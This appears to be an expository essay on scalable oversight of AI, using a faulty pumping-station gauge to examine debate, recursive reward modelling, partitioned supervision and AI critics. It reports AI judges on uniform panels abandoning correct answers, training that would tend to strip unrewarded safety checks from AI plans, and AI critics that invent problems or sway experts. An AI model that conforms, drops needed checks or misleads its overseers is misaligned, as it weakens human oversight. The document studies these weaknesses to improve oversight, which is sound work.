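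One pair of statements was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it had funded research and then decided such flights were not viable. One debater cited Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Looking up Concorde would have settled the matter, but participants were not allowed to consult outside sources, which left them in much the same position as a judge who hears two confident accounts of a gauge.

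Among the 92 judges in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen judges changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy among 80 other judges fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

Debate changed many more judgements from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but it didn't make the judges reliable. With 92 people, an accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Among judges who began with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the false statement. The final gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance, although the debate group started lower and improved much more.

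The results are much weaker than the 84% that Michael and colleagues reported. The questions, judges and debaters all differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of certified quotations. But we would expect such a gap if debate works best when the judge can see proof.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. When the judges were not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models had probably already learned many of these facts in training, but they could not have learned about an unrecorded fault in a gauge that way.

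### Juries and correct minorities

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. After the experiment, they put people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority's answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, which is only two more correct groups in each case. Most of the improvement therefore came from the debate.

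A judge's confidence may be more useful for deciding when to ask someone else. In a larger sample of people who had read debates, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of answers where the judge's confidence was at least 85 out of 100. A developer could accept the confident answers and send the other leaf questions to an expert. But only 27.6% of answers were that confident, and a quarter of those were wrong. A judge with no reason to doubt the gauge might never refer the question.

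Discussion after the debate did not make human judges more accurate. In groups that talked for three to ten minutes, accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People switched from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, so there was no clear sign that correct minorities were giving in to the majority.

AI judges who are in the minority on a panel may be more likely to abandon a right answer than to adopt one. Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy to start with either a true or a false belief about the topic. In panels of three, minority judges who started with the true belief abandoned the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while those who started with the false belief adopted it in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. After allowing for the number of tests they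 ran, the researchers could not rule out chance as the cause of these gaps.

Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. On seven-judge panels, 11.1% of judges in the minority who held the right answer abandoned it, while 27.8% of those who held the wrong answer switched to the right one. The difference from the uniform panels was too large to attribute to chance. Discussion also raised the mixed panels' overall accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave the judges on mixed panels different personalities, so the study doesn't show which kind of variety helped.

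Requiring a unanimous decision reduced accuracy the most. For uniform three-judge panels, it fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, but the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree were counted as wrong, which may explain much of the drop.

A mixed panel would make sense for questions its members can answer from what they have learned. But for the gauge, seven models from different companies would still all lack the same knowledge, and two generalists on a jury would probably outvote an operator.

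## Splitting a task so that each part reaches someone who can judge it

In a debate, an operator gets the question about the gauge only if the argument happens to narrow to it. A developer could instead divide the evaluation of a maintenance plan in advance and send each part to someone who can judge it.

### Recursive reward modelling at the pumping station

Recursive reward modelling, in which each newly trained AI helps people judge a more capable one, relies on this kind of division. Leike and colleagues suggest that an assistant could, for example, find relevant facts or solve a smaller problem that people give it. Each assistant's task must be simpler and narrower than the one it helps people judge. If an AI runs experiments and writes a research paper, an assistant can check whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately. Leike and colleagues compare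 the result to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate the people directly below.

Suppose the developer divides the evaluation of a maintenance plan into five questions. Does the plan meet the legal inspection dates? Are the spare parts in stock? Does the crew have time? What will the plan cost? Does the pressure reading allow a delay? Assistants answer these from the company's records, and a rater combines their answers. Even if all five answers are correct, Plan A will win because it is cheaper and nobody has asked whether the gauge is accurate.

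Leike and colleagues recognised this danger and say that the division must be exhaustive, because training may push any neglected aspect of the work in an arbitrary direction. With the gauge, the direction is predictable. A check takes a day, which counts against a plan on cost and crew time, and it earns no credit on any of the five questions. Training would therefore tend to remove such checks from the AI's plans.

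They propose having one AI suggest how to divide the evaluation and another look for what the first left out. The second AI could use general knowledge of instruments to add the question "When did someone last check the gauge?" It is less likely to think of something peculiar to the station, such as a valve that the crew leaves half open in winter. The crew could add questions like that if the developer asked what they would want to know before postponing an overhaul. An afternoon spent on this might produce questions that can be reused for many later plans.

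Leike and colleagues also suggest judging a division by its real-world results. If the pump breaks and someone traces the breakdown to the gauge, the developer can add a question about gauges for every station. That could prevent many later breakdowns, but each new kind of fault would have to do some damage before anyone asked about it.

They leave open whether errors grow as the procedure repeats. If each of five rounds has a 5% chance of losing an important question and nobody restores it, the question has a 77% chance of remaining after all five. Checkers who restore half of the lost questions within the same round would raise this to 88%. People also do a smaller share of the evaluation in each round, so an operator has fewer chances to notice that something is missing.

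### Missing information that AI reviewers overlook

The proposed remedy depends on AI noticing omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of altering it. In one paper, Litvak deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader should wonder whether they had tried many analyses and published only the successful ones, but no system raised that possibility.

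Combining different models helped considerably, whereas running the same model three times found nothing more. A developer who wants an AI to look for gaps in another AI's list should therefore probably use a different model. The finding about omissions is less secure. It rests on only seven errors, an AI did the scoring with only spot checks by Litvak, and no human reviewers took the same test. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of the best system's 512 comments on the ten papers were right.

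A missing disclosure statement should also be easier to notice than a faulty gauge. Researchers know that papers ought to include a disclosure statement, so they can put it on a checklist. A maintenance checklist could include the date of each instrument's last calibration, but it can't cover a quirk that nobody has described.

An AI may also approve work that has a visible flaw. In *Tampered ML* (2026), frontier models compared pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. They missed many of the flaws, and the order of the proposals affected their choices. They also favoured specific detail and conventional practice, even when the flaw lay in those features. A plan that quotes the pressure to two decimal places and follows the usual overhaul schedule would benefit from both preferences.

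### Parts that remain matters of judgement

Suppose the list does include the gauge, and the operator confirms that it reads high. Someone still has to decide whether a moderately worn pump can run for another year, and two experienced engineers might disagree. Bowkis and colleagues object that recursive reward modelling and debate both assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. They accept that dividing a task is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

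Reasonable answers to the parts can also combine into a bad verdict. Suppose three assistants each report a 90% chance that the pump is healthy, one judging from the pressure reading, one from an efficiency estimate, and one from a wear estimate. A rater who began with even odds and treated the reports as independent would multiply the three nine-to-one odds and get 729 to one. But if the efficiency and wear estimates were both calculated from the pressure reading, the odds are only about nine to one.

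Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing scalable oversight methods do not handle such correlations adequately. At the pumping station, the assistants could list the data behind each answer, so the rater would see the same gauge listed three times. Unwritten shared assumptions would be harder to find.

### Specialists who can only rule out an answer

Some tasks don't divide neatly. A patient's symptoms might point to several branches of medicine, and no single doctor may be able to name the illness, but a cardiologist might still be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from judgments like this, which only rule out an answer.

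Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. The method has four steps:

1. For each question, the developer picks one of the K specialists at random.
2. The specialist says whether the answer lies in their field.
3. A "yes" gives the developer the full answer. A "no" rules out one option.
4. On the questions where the specialist said no, the developer calculates q, the share of the AI's answers that avoid the rejected option.

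An answer can avoid the rejected option and still be wrong, so q is higher than the AI's accuracy, A. A right answer always avoids the rejected option. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have rejected any of them, so it avoids the rejected one with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1),

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

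With four options and q = 0.933, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2, or about 0.80. The AI chose the rejected option 6.7% of the time, and a randomly chosen specialist exposes only one wrong answer in three, so about 20% of the AI's answers must be wrong.

A rejection carries less information than a full answer. To estimate accuracy as precisely as n full answers would, a developer needs

(1 + (K − 2)/A) × n

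rejections. With four options and an accuracy of 0.80, the multiplier is 1 + 2/0.8 = 3.5, so 350 rejections match 100 full answers. Either set gives a typical error of 4 percentage points, while 100 rejections alone would give 7.5.

A developer may be able to use confirmed answers as well as rejections. If specialists can recognise the answers in their own fields, 400 questions with four options each will produce about 100 confirmed answers and 300 rejections. Combining the estimates from the two sets, with more weight on the more precise one, reduces the typical error from 4 points to about 2.9. Rejections are most useful when specialists can rule out their own fields but can't confirm an answer.

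### Tests in finance, medicine and training

Yin and colleagues tested the method on Japanese financial reports, which an AI had to assign to one of 16 industries, and on abstracts of medical papers, which it had to sort by type of disease. No specialists took part. The researchers generated the rejections from the answer keys, with K − 1 rejections for every full answer. The table gives the AI's estimated accuracy, with the typical error in percentage points:

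| Test | Full answers only | Rejections only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, 496 reports | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 18.0% ± 6.5 |
| Finance, 3,269 reports | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

Rejections worked well in medicine and poorly in finance. With 16 industries and an AI that is right about a fifth of the time, it takes about 70 rejections to match one full answer, and the test had only 15. Adding rejections to the full answers still reduced the typical error in every case.

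The training experiments changed how an AI system was organised without changing the underlying model. Yin and colleagues used two programs, ADAS and AFlow, that search for a good sequence of prompts and steps for answering questions. These programs normally score each candidate sequence on questions with known answers, but Yin and colleagues based the scores on rejections instead. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on graduate-level science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts.

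The researchers ran each search twice, once with q as the score and once with the corrected estimate of accuracy, and reported the better result. A developer who chooses one score in advance should therefore expect somewhat worse results. On science questions, ADAS reached 47.2% with q and 42.4% with the corrected estimate. On medical abstracts, it reached 61.6% with q and 67.8% with the corrected estimate. Yin and colleagues think the correction amplifies noise when the signal is weak, but the correction is a straight-line formula, so both scores rank the candidates in the same order on the same data. Chance may explain part of the difference, and the way the search programs use the size of a score may also contribute.

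### When rejections mislead

The method could help with finding faults at the pumping station. Suppose the flow seems too low, and an AI must choose between a failing motor, a stuck valve, a leaking pipe and a faulty gauge. An electrician might be able to rule out the motor while knowing nothing about the other three. The electrician doesn't have to explain why, so the method suits tacit knowledge. Yin and colleagues give a similar example from software, where engineers confirm that a bug does not come from their own component.

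The formula depends on choosing specialists at random. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. If the developer always asked about the wrong answer the AI was most likely to choose, q could fall to 0.80, and the estimated accuracy would be 40%. If the developer always asked about an option too implausible for the AI to choose, q would be 1 and the estimate would be 100%. Specialists who respond only to the easy questions could distort the result in the same way.

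Rejections must also be reliable. If specialists wrongly reject 5% of the answers that lie in their fields, regardless of what the AI says, an AI that is 80% accurate will appear to be about 76% accurate. Yin and colleagues point to variants of the method for biased or noisy rejections, but did not test them with real specialists.

Finally, the developer must know all the relevant fields in advance. Suppose the list contains only the motor, the valve and the pipe, but the gauge is at fault. Every specialist will correctly say that their part is not at fault, and the AI will be wrong whatever it chooses. It will still avoid the randomly rejected option two thirds of the time, so the formula estimates its accuracy on such questions at 2 × 2/3 − 1, or 33%, when it is actually zero.

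The developer could detect this by putting some of the questions to all three specialists. If each of them reliably says no, the right answer must be a cause that nobody thought to list, though this check would not identify it as the gauge.

### AI critics and the FindTheFlaws datasets

An AI critic describes possible flaws in a piece of work, so that a person doesn't have to search all of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that in experiments from 2022 and 2024, critics helped people detect flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes invented problems. In the 2022 experiments, larger models were better critics, but they also produced work that was harder to criticise.

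To test critics, researchers need flawed work in which experts have already marked the errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled such datasets in *FindTheFlaws*, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. They tested whether models could tell correct solutions from flawed ones, and whether the models identified the same error as the experts.

On one set of medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80.4% of the flawed solutions, and a single clinician did so in 34.4%. The clinician faced a demanding standard, because the researchers had used the views of several clinicians to decide what the errors were. On a separate surgery dataset, the best model identified the error in 81.9% of flawed sentences. Three clinicians, judged by their majority view, did so in 84.6%, but they were tested on only 39 flawed sentences.

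Detecting that something is wrong turned out to be a different skill from finding the error. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at finding the mistake. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the flaw in 40.1% of these arguments, compared with 26.4% for the human baseline.

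These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are probably better critics. But an expert with the right general knowledge could find all the errors in these datasets by reading the solutions. The results therefore suggest that critics can take over much of the checking that depends on written knowledge. They provide little evidence about whether critics can check facts like the state of the gauge.

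In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made, and 81.8% of these were correct.

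Three AI reviewers together made only 46.3% of the criticisms that the human reviewers raised. Part of this gap arose because each AI review was capped at five points, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. But the scientists also found that the AI reviewers had a limited grasp of the conventions of particular subfields, which reviewers often learn through practice.

### Whether a critic can prompt an expert to notice something

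The three AI reviewers made fewer than half of the human reviewers' criticisms, but they commented on the same part of the paper in 83.0% of cases. Pointing to the right place may be enough for a situated expert. An operator who reads that Plan A relies on the pressure gauge may remember the repair, even if she would not have thought of it while reading the whole plan. The critic only needs to notice that the plan depends on the gauge.

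None of these studies tests whether a critic can prompt such a memory. The closest evidence comes from Recchia and colleagues' experiment, in which 192 people discussed difficult questions with an unreliable AI. Half of them first saw the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This did not clearly improve overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions the AI had got wrong.

The researchers also examined 72 conversations in which people found the right answer although the AI's original answer had been wrong. In 20, the AI supported the right answer this time. In another 40, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from what the AI told them, or both. An unreliable critic can therefore help people doubt and reason. But these participants had little special knowledge to remember, so the experiment can't show whether a pump operator would recall the repair.

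A critic could also keep an operator from using her own knowledge. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, raters with AI help caught fewer of the AI's errors. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who used the same AI critique rated a research paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and eight people are too few to establish that the critique caused the narrower range. But if it did, it removed the kind of outlying judgement that a developer would want to investigate.

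Long lists of doubts are another problem. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference, where people valued the thoroughness of AI reviews but complained about their length, minor objections and misreadings. The best system in Litvak's test made about 51 comments per paper. An operator who spent two minutes on each of 51 comments about a maintenance plan would need 102 minutes, far more than the 30 minutes she was assumed to need to judge the plan herself.

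Having the expert complete a review before seeing the critic's comments may reduce the risk that the critic sways the expert. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a tool at another AI conference, ICLR 2025, that commented on a review only after the reviewer had submitted it. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned randomised experiment with 50 students. Each student will complete a review that can't be changed afterwards, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. The researchers will count the major problems and the false problems that each group reports.

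A water company could run a similar test on old maintenance plans with faults that only the crew knew about. Operators would first record their own verdicts. Half would then get a short list of the instruments and assumptions behind each plan, but no opinion of the plan's quality. The other half would get the same extra time but no list. If operators with the list named more real faults and few false ones, the list would have helped them use knowledge they had not volunteered. If false alarms rose just as much, the list would mainly have made them more suspicious.
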